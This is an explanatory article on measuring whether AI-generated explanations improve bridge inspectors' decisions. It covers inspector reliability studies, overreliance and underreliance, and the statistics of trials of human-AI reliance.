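# Do AI-generated explanations improve human decisions in structural inspection?

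## What does an inspector decide, and what can an AI explanation add?

Structural inspection is the periodic examination of bridges, buildings and other structures for damage that threatens their safety or shortens their life. The work is mostly visual. A trained person looks at the concrete and steel, taps some of it with a hammer, takes photographs and writes a report. According to *BridgeEQA* (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the United States requires a routine inspection at least every two years for every public highway bridge longer than 20 feet. Japan requires a close-up look at every road bridge every five years. It has about 730,000 bridges, and experienced inspectors are retiring faster than agencies can replace them, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (Yasuno, 2026).

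Software based on artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of the visual inspection. Researchers train it on inspection photographs, and it returns a *recommendation*, an output that the inspector may accept or reject, such as "crack", a damage grade or "close the bridge". Many systems also display an *explanation*, which is anything shown with the recommendation to convey why the AI made it. For a crack in a steel girder, the word "crack" on the screen is the recommendation, and a coloured patch over the suspect weld is an explanation. The patch takes work to produce and time to read, so it matters whether it leads the inspector to a better decision than the word alone would.

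### Four judgements on one bridge

On 11 May 2021, inspectors on a routine visit to the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis, Tennessee, found a crack in a tie girder, the long horizontal beam that holds the two feet of an arch together. They called for an emergency shutdown, and the bridge stayed closed until 2 August, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. Within days, the Arkansas Department of Transportation (ARDOT) confirmed that a drone video from May 2019 already showed the damage. ARDOT dismissed the employee who had led the annual inspections of September 2019 and September 2020 and had reported nothing wrong with the girders. He said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the fracture, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*.

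An inspector facing that girder must decide whether there is damage, where it is, how severe it is, and what to do about it. German inspectors work in much the same order. According to *dacl10k* (2023), a benchmark for software that outlines bridge damage in photographs, they find a defect, note its class, size and location on a sketch, work out a condition grade, and recommend repair, a traffic load limit or a new structure.

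If software had screened the 2019 drone footage for damage, its recommendation would have been the single word "crack" on a few frames. The usual explanation for such a flag is a *heatmap*, an overlay marking the regions of the image that contributed most to the AI's output. The inspector has reason to zoom in if the bright region follows the dark line in the steel, and reason to doubt the flag if it sits on a shadow or a water stain.

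To decide where the damage is (*localisation*), the inspector marks it in the image and then identifies its position on the structure. A recommendation and an explanation can look identical here. A box around the crack is a recommendation about location if the inspector copies it into the report, but an explanation if it highlights the region to justify the word "crack". The evidence that could explain a location is mostly other photographs. Varghese and colleagues test models that answer questions about a whole bridge from an average of about 48 pictures. The models must cite the pictures that support each answer, because human inspectors also have to support their ratings with photographs. A wide view next to the close-up lets the inspector check which girder and span the crack is on.

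Judging severity is harder. American inspectors give each main component a *condition rating* from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and Japanese engineers use the letters a to e. Some software grades severity by measuring the damage. *Attention-Enhanced Co-Interactive Fusion Network (AECIF-Net) for Automated Structural Condition Assessment* (2023) sorts steel elements into Good, Fair, Poor and Severe by the share of the surface that has corroded, with cut-offs at 0, 25 and 50 percent. Explaining such a grade takes almost no extra work, because the inspector can look at the outlined rust and judge whether it covers a third of the beam.

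How serious a crack is depends on where it is as well as how long it is. In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) point out that a 1-inch crack in a weld on the tension side of a fracture-critical girder, one whose failure could bring down the span, matters more than a 3-inch crack in the web of one girder among many. A useful explanation of a crack's grade would therefore have to include the member and the load on it. The explanation could also name a cause. In *Bridge Damage Cause Estimation Using Multiple Images Based on Visual Question Answering*, Yamane, Chun and colleagues (2023) built a system that asks successive questions of several photographs to narrow down why a member has deteriorated. Their model named the damage correctly 68.9 percent of the time, so a cause inferred from its answers may be based on the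 wrong damage. Alternatively, the explanation could show a photograph of an earlier crack at the same kind of weld, with the grade that engineers gave it and what happened to it afterward.

Agencies use condition ratings to plan repairs and as flags when evaluating permits for overweight vehicles, as TxDOT's *Definition of Condition Ratings* sets out for Texas. Yasuno's system describes a photograph in sentences and uses the description to assign one of five repair priorities, from Immediate to Minimal. An explanation in sentences is a *written rationale*. For the tie girder, it might read: "Deep crack in a main tension member with no alternative load path; close pending repair." A *counterfactual* explanation states what would have to differ for the output to change. For example, the same crack in a secondary brace would call for repair without closure. *Integrating Evidence into the Design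 of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) describes counterfactuals among other kinds of explanation for construction software.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the AI's output, and *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, software might label a weld "crack" because of a streak of rust, since rust streaks often accompanied cracks in its training photographs. A heatmap that highlights the streak would be faithful, though the inspector may well find it odd. A written explanation that cites "linear separation along the edge of the weld" would be plausible but unfaithful, and would give the inspector no clue that the label was based on rust.

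Love and colleagues describe how deep-learning models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features unrelated to the disease, appeared highly accurate, and then failed in new clinical settings. A model trained on inspection photographs could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by relying on chalk marks that an earlier inspector left beside a known crack.

A description can be wrong about the bridge and still faithfully record what led to the recommendation. *Quantized Vision-Language Models for Damage Assessment* (2026) warns that a general-purpose model's descriptions of bridge damage are "not necessarily accurate", and that the model does poorly on efflorescence, the white deposit that water leaves on concrete. Yasuno's system comes close to providing a faithful record, because fixed rules compute the repair priority from the member, severity, location and extent given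 in the model's text. But the rules don't explain why the model produced that text from the photograph.

The photographs a model cites may also not be the basis for its rating. Varghese and colleagues use a second model to score these citations against the photographs that inspectors had linked to the same finding. The scores correlate strongly with human judgements of relevance (0.817). But a model that cited the photographs an inspector would choose would score just as well if it had based its rating on something else.

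An inspector can make two kinds of error in responding to an AI recommendation. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, as when the software passes a cracked weld as sound and the inspector agrees. *Underreliance* is rejecting a correct one, as when the software flags a real crack and the inspector dismisses it as a scratch in the paint. Love and colleagues expect explanations to curb overreliance by giving people something to scrutinise. They base this on a literature review, not an experiment with inspectors, and a persuasive explanation for a wrong recommendation could just as easily increase overreliance.

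### How reliable are inspectors without AI?

Inspectors' judgements vary even without AI advice. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (Moore, Phares and colleagues, 2001) reports a study in which FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, had state bridge inspectors complete ten tasks at seven test bridges. The 49 inspectors came from 25 states, according to UTRC, a transport research centre that later worked with the data. Each main bridge component received between four and five different condition ratings on average. Whichever rating was correct for each component, at least 48 percent of the individual ratings had to be wrong. Measured against the research team's reference ratings, 58 percent were wrong.

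In 2001, Moore and colleagues predicted that 95 percent of inspectors' ratings would fall within two points of the average and only 68 percent within one. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good components too low and poor ones too high, so a large share of the ratings fell between 5 and 7. These results are hard to reconcile with TxDOT's description of condition ratings as "objective and not opinions". Varghese and colleagues cite work in which experts typically agree to within one point, which is closer agreement than Moore and colleagues predicted. FHWA has since replaced its coding guide, with effect from the end of 2025, and the spread of ratings may differ under the new specification.

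The 2001 inspectors did worst at finding small cracks. On one steel bridge, they had more than 300 chances to spot small crack indications at welds and made 12 correct calls, or 3.9 percent. Seven inspectors accounted for all 12, and the other 37 found none. By contrast, 41 of 42 inspectors noted general corrosion on a second, more deteriorated bridge. Part of the reason they missed cracks is that about 40 percent gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Those who found a crack tended to stand closer, change their viewing angle more often and use a flashlight.

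In the same study, 22 teams surveyed a concrete deck for delamination, where a layer of concrete separates beneath the surface, mostly by dragging a chain over it and listening. The research team put the delaminated share at about 19 percent. The teams' average estimate was 13 percent, and only five teams came within five percentage points of the research team's figure. The teams also disagreed about where the delamination was. When Moore and colleagues overlaid all the maps, the patches that at least one team had marked covered 69 percent of the deck. The teams could not chalk the surface and had to draw on unlined paper, so some of this disagreement probably comes from inaccurate recording.

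Eighteen years later, Campbell and colleagues ran a more controlled test of crack detection at Purdue University. They built a steel frame that mimics a two-span highway bridge and hung test pieces from it 25 feet above the ground, with 70 known cracks among 147 painted pieces. The cracks ran from half an inch to 5⅜ inches. Thirty working inspectors examined the pieces from a lift, taking just over four hours each on average. They found an average of 46 of the 70 cracks (65 percent); the best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. A 1-inch crack had a 50 percent chance of being found, and the chance reached 90 percent only at 5½ inches. All thirty inspectors missed the same 3¼-inch crack.

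Inspectors also reported many cracks that were not there. False alarms ranged from 14 to 268 per inspector and averaged 90, though this count includes spots marked only as "possible" cracks for follow-up. Inspectors who reported more cracks did not tend to find more of the real ones. Their estimates of crack length, the simplest component of severity, were also inconsistent. They tended to underestimate cracks in the girder pieces and overestimate those at welded cover plates, with a scatter of more than an inch in both cases. Inspectors viewing from the ground, as in a routine inspection, detected 4 percent of the cracks, though some cracks could not be seen from there.

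The gap between 3.9 percent in the 2001 study and 65 percent in the Purdue study probably comes more from differences in the tasks than from progress in training. Purdue's inspectors knew they were looking for cracks, and many of the cracks were long. The 2001 inspectors had to note every kind of deficiency, and the weld indications were small. Everyday work probably resembles the 2001 task more, because most welds inspectors look at are sound.

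In *Experimental Study on Inspector Attributes Influencing Crack Detection*, Takeya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how to predict who will be good at detecting cracks. They drew seven cracks in red pencil, 30 to 76 millimetres long, on a footbridge at the Institute of Science Tokyo. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and had up to 20 minutes. (The text counts 15 participants, but the results tables list 16.) Individual detection rates ranged from 29 to 100 percent. Adding up the results in the published table shows that five students with no inspection experience made 25 of 35 possible detections, three experienced inspectors who normally carry out general inspections made 10 of 21, and three railway researchers who knew how fatigue cracks start made 17 of 21.

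The groups had only two to five people each, so these results don't settle which attribute matters, and Takeya and colleagues say that neither fatigue knowledge nor field experience alone looks decisive. At Purdue, too, detection fell very slightly with years of experience. The Tokyo interviews are more suggestive than the scores. The railway researchers mostly said they had used fatigue mechanics to decide where to look, whereas most other participants said they had found cracks while following the welds or had checked places that resembled one where they had already found a crack. Takeya and colleagues conclude that familiarity with typical crack locations could raise detection even without an understanding of the theory. They have training in mind, but an AI system that displays a similar past case would give the inspector the same sort of example during an inspection. Their experiment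 did not involve AI and did not count false alarms.

### The same recommendation, with and without its reason

Inspectors missed a third of the cracks in a test devoted to cracks, so software has plenty of room to help. It might do so without an explanation, just by directing someone to the right weld. On the Interstate 40 bridge, the word "crack" on a frame of the 2019 video might have been enough. An experiment that compares inspectors who have both a recommendation and an explanation with inspectors who have neither therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation.

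To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, researchers give two groups of inspectors the same structures and the same recommendations, including some wrong ones, but show the explanation to only one group. The other group is the *recommendation-only condition*. Researchers then compare each inspector's final decision (whether there is a crack, where it is, its grade, and what action to take) with the true condition of the structure, weighting each kind of error by how serious its consequences are. If the two groups decide equally well, the explanation has not improved the decisions, even if the inspectors liked having it.

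## How can we tell whether an explanation improved a decision?

Comparing inspectors who see an AI recommendation and its explanation with inspectors who see only the recommendation isolates the effect of the explanation. A full experiment also has a third group that gets no AI output, to show whether inspectors do better with AI help than on their own. The difference in performance between this group and the recommendation-only group is the effect of the recommendation.

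In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared three groups in an online experiment. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People without AI were right 46 percent of the time. People who saw a simulated AI's recommendation were right 68 percent of the time, and people who also saw an explanation were right 74 percent of the time. The recommendation accounted for 22 points of the 28-point gain, and the explanation added the other 6.

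Researchers can also score the AI's recommendations on their own, which requires no extra participants. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call it *complementarity* when a person's involvement makes the final decisions better than the AI's own output. The food experiment did not achieve complementarity. The simulated AI was right on 75 percent of the plates, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation.

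### Counting errors and weighing them

Suppose three groups of inspectors judge the same 100 photographs of welds, of which 40 show a crack and 60 show sound steel. The AI misses 10 of the cracks and raises 10 false alarms. The table gives the final decisions of a typical inspector in each group. All the numbers are invented.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Loss if a miss costs 20 |
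|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 80% | 79.2% | 1.64 | 210 |
| Inspectors, no AI | 12 | 18 | 70% | 70.0% | 1.05 | 258 |
| Recommendation only | 7 | 11 | 82% | 82.1% | 1.84 | 151 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 9 | 9 | 82% | 81.3% | 1.79 | 189 |

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of cracked welds that the inspector judges cracked. It is 33 out of 40 (82.5 percent) in the recommendation-only group and 31 out of 40 (77.5 percent) in the group with explanations. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of sound welds that the inspector judges cracked. It is 11 out of 60 (18.3 percent) in the recommendation-only group and 9 out of 60 (15 percent) with explanations. Neither rate means much alone, because an inspector could get a perfect hit rate by calling every weld cracked.

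Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 82 percent in both groups. It is a poor measure when damage is rare. If 2 welds in 100 are cracked, an inspector who calls them all sound is 98 percent accurate but misses both cracks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cracked welds judged correctly and the share of sound welds judged correctly, (H + 1 − F) / 2. That inspector would score 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. Researchers who tested heatmaps with factory workers used this measure. In the invented experiment, the two groups have nearly the same balanced accuracy.

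A hit rate can fall because inspectors have become worse at seeing cracks, or because they have become less willing to call a doubtful mark a crack. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An inspector who calls sound welds cracked as often as cracked ones has a d′ of 0. The recommendation-only group scores 0.935 − (−0.903) = 1.84, and the group with explanations scores 0.755 − (−1.036) = 1.79. Their ability to tell cracked welds from sound ones is nearly the same. What changed is their readiness to report a crack, since they reported 44 without explanations and 40 with them. (The formula assumes that the visual evidence has the same bell-shaped spread for cracked and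 sound welds, and it fails if either rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent.)

Neither accuracy nor d′ accounts for what an error costs. *Cost-weighted loss* is the sum of the number of misses and the number of false alarms, each multiplied by its cost. If a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, the recommendation-only group has a loss of 7 × 20 + 11 = 151, and the group with explanations has a loss of 9 × 20 + 9 = 189, even though the two groups are equally accurate. The recommendation cut the loss from 258 to 151, and adding the explanation raised it by 38.

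An agency has to choose the cost ratio before it sees the results, or it could pick the ratio that favours the software it has bought. The share of photographs that show cracked welds matters as much as the ratio. With 40 cracked welds in 100, explanations increase the loss whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. On a real bridge, perhaps 1 weld in 100 is cracked. If both groups kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, then over 1,000 welds the explanations would add half a missed crack and prevent 33 false alarms. They would do harm only if a miss were more than 66 times as bad as a false alarm. It could easily be that bad in a tie girder like the one at Memphis, where a miss could lead to a collapse and a false alarm leads only to another look from a lift. For a hairline crack in a secondary brace, the explanations might well be worth having.

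### Long cracks, short cracks and ratings

Engineers who test inspection methods plot the *probability of detection*, or POD, against crack size, because a single hit rate combines results for half-inch cracks and five-inch ones. In its standard for inspections with a hit-or-miss result, ASTM (2023) uses a for the size of a flaw and aₚ for the size that an inspection detects with probability p. A second subscript gives the statistical confidence, so the size usually written a₉₀/₉₅ is an upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, on the crack size that inspectors find 90 percent of the time. It is larger than a₉₀ because a trial with few cracks gives an uncertain estimate.

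One common formula for the curve makes the log of the odds of detection rise in a straight line with the log of crack size:

ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = α + β ln a

According to the aircraft damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth modelling program, this formula is practically indistinguishable from the main alternative, the cumulative lognormal curve. A log-odds curve through the two Purdue results, 50 percent at 1 inch and 90 percent at 5½ inches, has α = 0 and β of about 1.29. On this curve, the chance of detection is 71 percent for a 2-inch crack and 82 percent for a 3¼-inch crack, the length of the one that every Purdue inspector missed. A crack's visibility depends only partly on its length, and ASTM warns that being able to detect a flaw of one size does not guarantee finding a larger one.

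In a trial of explanations, researchers would fit one curve per group. An explanation that lowered a₉₀ from 5½ inches to 4 would let inspectors catch cracks earlier in their growth, but the overall hit rate might barely change if most of the test cracks were very long or very short. Testing a single crack size is simpler. AFGROW describes this as NASA's method for qualifying inspection vendors, whereas the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve. An inspector with a true 90 percent chance of detecting a crack of the chosen size would find 29 out of 29 only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). A perfect score on 29 cracks therefore barely supports a claim of at least 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence, and a single miss would make the claim fail.

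A POD curve doesn't measure false alarms, so researchers also need the false-alarm rate. That rate can be hard to calculate because an inspector can mark several spots on one test piece, so there is no obvious number of undamaged places to divide by. Before a trial, researchers have to decide what counts as one place and how close a mark must be to a crack to count as finding it.

For condition ratings, the simplest measure is the *rating error*, the inspector's rating minus the reference rating. If a deck's reference rating is 4 and three inspectors give it 4, 5 and 6, their errors are 0, 1 and 2. The errors average 1 point in size, and both inspectors who erred rated the deck healthier than it is. If the inspectors had given 3, 4 and 5, their errors would average two-thirds of a point in size but show no bias, because the high and low ratings cancel out. Researchers should report both the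 size and the direction of errors, because overrating a weak deck delays its repair, while underrating a good one wastes money.

Ratings also let researchers measure how far a recommendation moves an inspector. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes *weight of advice* as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's on a continuous scale. An inspector who first rates the deck 6, sees a recommendation of 4 and settles on 5 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. The inspector should have moved further if the deck's true rating is 4, and should not have moved at all if it is 6.

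### Equal accuracy can hide opposite behaviour

In the invented experiment, the inspectors who see only recommendations end up agreeing with the AI on 82 of the 100 photographs, and those who also see explanations agree on 94. Because a weld is either cracked or sound, we can work out from these totals how each group used the recommendations.

The AI made 20 errors. The recommendation-only inspectors overruled it 18 times and finished with 18 errors, two fewer than the AI, so 10 of their overrides must have corrected an error and 8 must have introduced one. The inspectors with explanations overruled the AI only 6 times and also finished with 18 errors, so they corrected 4 errors and introduced 2. Inspectors therefore caught half of the AI's errors without explanations but only a fifth with them. Those with explanations also rejected fewer of the 80 correct recommendations, 2 instead of 8.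 Overreliance rose and underreliance fell by the same number of cases, which left accuracy unchanged.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive this relationship for the general case. Final accuracy is the percentage of all recommendations that are correct and accepted, plus the percentage that are wrong and overridden. Here that is 72 + 10 in one group and 78 + 4 in the other, so both total 82. In their example, an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and two kinds of explanation each raise final accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. One does so by reducing agreement with the AI from 50 to 30 percent, and the other by raising it from 50 to 90 percent.

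The rate of agreement also limits how accurate inspectors can be. If they agree with an 80-percent-accurate AI on 94 photographs out of 100, they can't score above 86 percent, however well they choose which six to overrule. If they agree on 82, the limit is 98 percent. A researcher who looked only at the quality of the overrides would miss this. With explanations, the share of overrides that were right rose from 10 in 18 to 4 in 6, but the number of AI errors that inspectors accepted also rose, from 10 to 16.

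An experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. Adding explanations in sentences raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise appropriate reliance.

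### What did the inspector think before seeing the recommendation?

When an inspector accepts an AI's incorrect recommendation to rate a cracked structure as sound, they may have noticed the crack and then changed their mind, or they may never have seen it. The final decision is the same, but the recommendation did harm only in the first case. Researchers distinguish the two cases by asking for the inspector's judgement before and after showing the recommendation.

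*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) uses this procedure to define two ratios. Both exclude all cases in which the person and the AI initially agreed.

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the correct answer.

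Suppose the inspectors in the invented experiment first judged the photographs alone, did as well as the no-AI group, and then disagreed with the AI on 38 welds. The AI was right on 24 of these and the inspector on 14. In the recommendation-only group, inspectors switched to the correct answer on 16 of the 24, a RAIR of 67 percent, and kept their own correct answer on 10 of the 14, an RSR of 71 percent. Explanations made inspectors more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so RAIR rose to 92 percent (22 of 24) and RSR fell to 29 percent (4 of 14).

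Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in a study of 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6 percent without the highlighting and 38.9 percent with it, a borderline significant difference. RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't just following the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR. The evidence for this is limited because each RSR figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a real drop of several points could easily have gone undetected.

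The ratios moved in opposite directions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only marked influential features, and lowered RSR by between 1 and 25 percent compared with no explanation. The 2026 study of explanations written in sentences found no measurable change in how often people overrode wrong advice. The 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes research on the validity of such measures across fields as limited, so a trial with bridge inspectors should publish the counts of errors and switches alongside any ratio.

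Asking for a first judgement changes the task. An inspector who has already judged a weld sound may stick to that judgement, and one who has already studied the weld without AI is better prepared to spot a bad recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that asking first kept their RAIR low. It also differs from many jobs, where people see the software's output from the start, as an inspector would if a tablet drew a box around a suspect weld. Researchers can instead show the recommendation at once and estimate the first judgement from people who worked without AI. If 70 percent of the no-AI group find a particular crack, then about 70 percent of the other inspectors would probably have found it without AI too. This estimate is only an average, so it can't show which inspectors changed their minds.

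### Separating bad luck from bad judgement

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. They therefore don't count every accepted AI mistake as overreliance. For example, if an inspector can see nothing in a murky photograph and the AI is right on nine in ten such photographs, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

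The *baseline* is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. In the invented experiment that is the AI, which made 80 correct decisions in 100. The *benchmark* is what an ideal decision-maker would score by choosing case by case between the inspector's first answer and the AI's. The two agreed on 62 welds and were both right on 56. If the photographs held enough information to settle all 38 disagreements, the benchmark would be 56 + 38 = 94. Careful judgement could therefore add up to 14 correct decisions to the baseline. Both groups of inspectors scored 82, only 2 above the baseline.

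The method then divides the 12 missing correct decisions into two parts. The recommendation-only inspectors sided with the AI in 20 of the 38 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who sided with it equally often would have done so in 20 of the 24 cases where the AI was right, and scored 90. So 4 of the missing decisions come from siding with the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and the other 8 from siding with it on the wrong welds, which they call *discrimination loss*. They express both as fractions of the 14. The inspectors with explanations sided with the AI 32 times. The ideal score at that rate is 86, so their reliance loss is 8 and their discrimination loss is 4.

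The inspectors without explanations already follow the AI about as often as they should, but they need a way to tell which recommendations are doubtful. The inspectors with explanations mainly need to accept fewer recommendations. The framework works with any scoring rule, so an agency could score decisions by cost-weighted loss instead of by whether they are correct.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. They found that most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce it. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but this accounted for little of the loss. For an inspection tool, these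 results would be a reason to show where the AI tends to fail, for example on wet concrete or on welds in shadow.

The benchmark is hard to estimate. If every photograph is different, an analyst can't know how often the AI is right on similar photographs, and an ideal decision-maker fitted to the trial data memorizes the answers. That makes the benchmark too high, as it may be at 94 here. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower figure by grouping similar cases. They add that an explanation derived from the photograph and the AI's output gives a perfect reasoner no new information. If it helps, it does so by making up for the limits of a real inspector, who may not have noticed the thin dark line beside the stiffener.

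### Why not just ask inspectors whether it helped?

Researchers often use questionnaires to ask people about trust, satisfaction and understanding, because this is much easier than running a trial. Another shortcut is a *proxy task*, in which people look at an explanation and guess what the AI will decide. Accurate guesses are supposed to show that the explanation has helped people understand roughly how the AI behaves.

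Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts against real decisions, using the same plates of food. The explanations either showed four similar plates whose fat content the AI knew or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people guessed the AI's answer equally well with either style (64 percent), but more of them trusted and preferred the example plates. When other people had to judge the fat content themselves, the preference reversed, and 65 percent trusted the ingredient lists more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48 percent of the time with ingredient lists and 63 percent with example plates. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two styles.

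The proxy task showed no difference in performance, and in the questionnaire given after real decisions, participants favoured the explanation that had led them to accept more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues think proxy tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanation. Someone with a real decision to make can ignore it, or glance at it and take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. An inspector with four hours of welds ahead has good reason only to glance at it. The participants were online workers judging food in sessions of about ten minutes, so the result doesn't tell us which style of explanation suits bridge inspection. It does show that people can prefer an explanation that leads to worse decisions, so ratings aren't a safe substitute for measuring performance.

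More recent work finds a loose connection between how much people say they rely on an AI and how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, self-reports would only show how often people followed the AI, not whether they followed it in the right cases.

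### Where do the right answers come from?

All of these measures compare a decision with the structure's true condition, which somebody has to establish. According to the handbook hosted by AFGROW, testers can demonstrate crack-detection capability only on representative structures with known crack sizes. The Purdue frame met that standard. On existing structures, testers can check a suspect weld with a more sensitive method such as magnetic-particle testing, or drill a core from a concrete deck to see whether the layers have separated. Sometimes the true condition becomes known later. The 2019 drone video became a test case with a known answer once the Memphis fracture was discovered.

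Labels from old inspection reports are the cheapest source of correct answers, but also the least reliable. Inspectors in the FHWA study missed nearly all the small weld cracks, so many welds recorded as sound may not be. If a trial used these labels, an inspector who found such a crack would be scored as raising a false alarm. The problem is worse if the AI learned from the same reports, because it will tend to repeat the inspectors' oversights. Accepting those mistakes would then count as correct, and an explanation that encouraged people to accept them would appear to improve their decisions. Even a few wrong labels could affect the result, since the two groups in the invented experiment differ by only two misses among 40 cracks.

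No physical test gives the true condition rating or shows whether closing a bridge was right, so researchers usually need a panel of engineers to set the reference answers. The panel should have more information than the participants, such as test results and load calculations. Its members should decide without seeing the AI's output, or their answers will be biased towards the AI's.

### How many inspectors does a trial need?

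Suppose inspectors who see only the recommendation overrule half of the AI's wrong recommendations, and an agency wants to know whether explanations raise that to 60 percent. By convention, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false positive, counting differences in either direction. The number of judgements needed in each group is

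n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 384

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The terms in brackets measure the variability of the two proportions, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many judgements. Only judgements on wrong recommendations count towards the 384.

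The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same inspector are correlated because some inspectors are more sceptical of the AI than others and overrule it more often. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per inspector and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same inspector. If each inspector sees 40 wrong recommendations and ρ is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. Each group then needs 384 × 4.9, or about 1,882 judgements, which means 48 inspectors instead of the 10 that would be enough if the judgements were independent.

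The explanation and recommendation-only groups would need 96 inspectors in total, more than the FHWA and Purdue studies had combined, and a no-AI group would add more. Showing each inspector more photographs would reduce the number needed only slightly. If each inspector saw 80 wrong recommendations, twice as many, each group would still need 43 inspectors. With a correlation of 0.1, each group would need at least 39, however many photographs each inspector saw.

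A study needs fewer inspectors if each one works both ways, with explanations on half the photographs and without them on the other half. Each inspector is then compared with themselves, so it no longer matters that some are more sceptical than others. With 20 wrong recommendations under each condition, about 18 inspectors in total would be enough if explanations affected everyone equally. They probably don't, so the study would need more. What inspectors learn from explanations may also carry over to the photographs without them. For example, an inspector who has learned from heatmaps that the AI reacts to rust streaks will remember this when the heatmaps are gone. Half the inspectors should therefore start without explanations.

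Ignoring the correlation between one person's answers makes weak results look strong. In the food experiment, 84 people who saw recommendations gave 24 answers each, or 2,016 in total. The degrees of freedom reported for the comparison of 68 and 74 percent imply that the analysis treated all the answers as independent. If the correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 3.3, and the difference would fall well short of significance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but the repeat would have the same weakness if it was analyzed the same way.

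The photographs need to vary for a similar reason. If 96 inspectors all judge the same five wrong recommendations, the trial measures precisely how inspectors respond to those five but provides little evidence about how they would respond to others. A single unusual case, like Purdue's 3¼-inch crack, could determine the result.

### The trouble with planting extra mistakes

A trial of overreliance needs many cases in which the AI is wrong, and these are rare with good inspection software. To show each inspector 40 wrong recommendations from an AI that errs on 5 percent of welds, researchers would need 800 photographs per person, more than five times the number of test pieces that the Purdue inspectors examined in four hours. Researchers can reduce this number by choosing more of the cases that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. Their AI was 86 percent accurate,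 but they chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of those that participants saw.

People notice when an AI is often wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people soon over-relied on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less reliable systems. An inspector who has just caught three bad recommendations will examine the next one closely, but might accept it without checking after 200 good ones in a row. A trial with many planted errors can therefore underestimate overreliance in the field. It may also underestimate the value of an explanation that prompts people to check, because participants are already checking.

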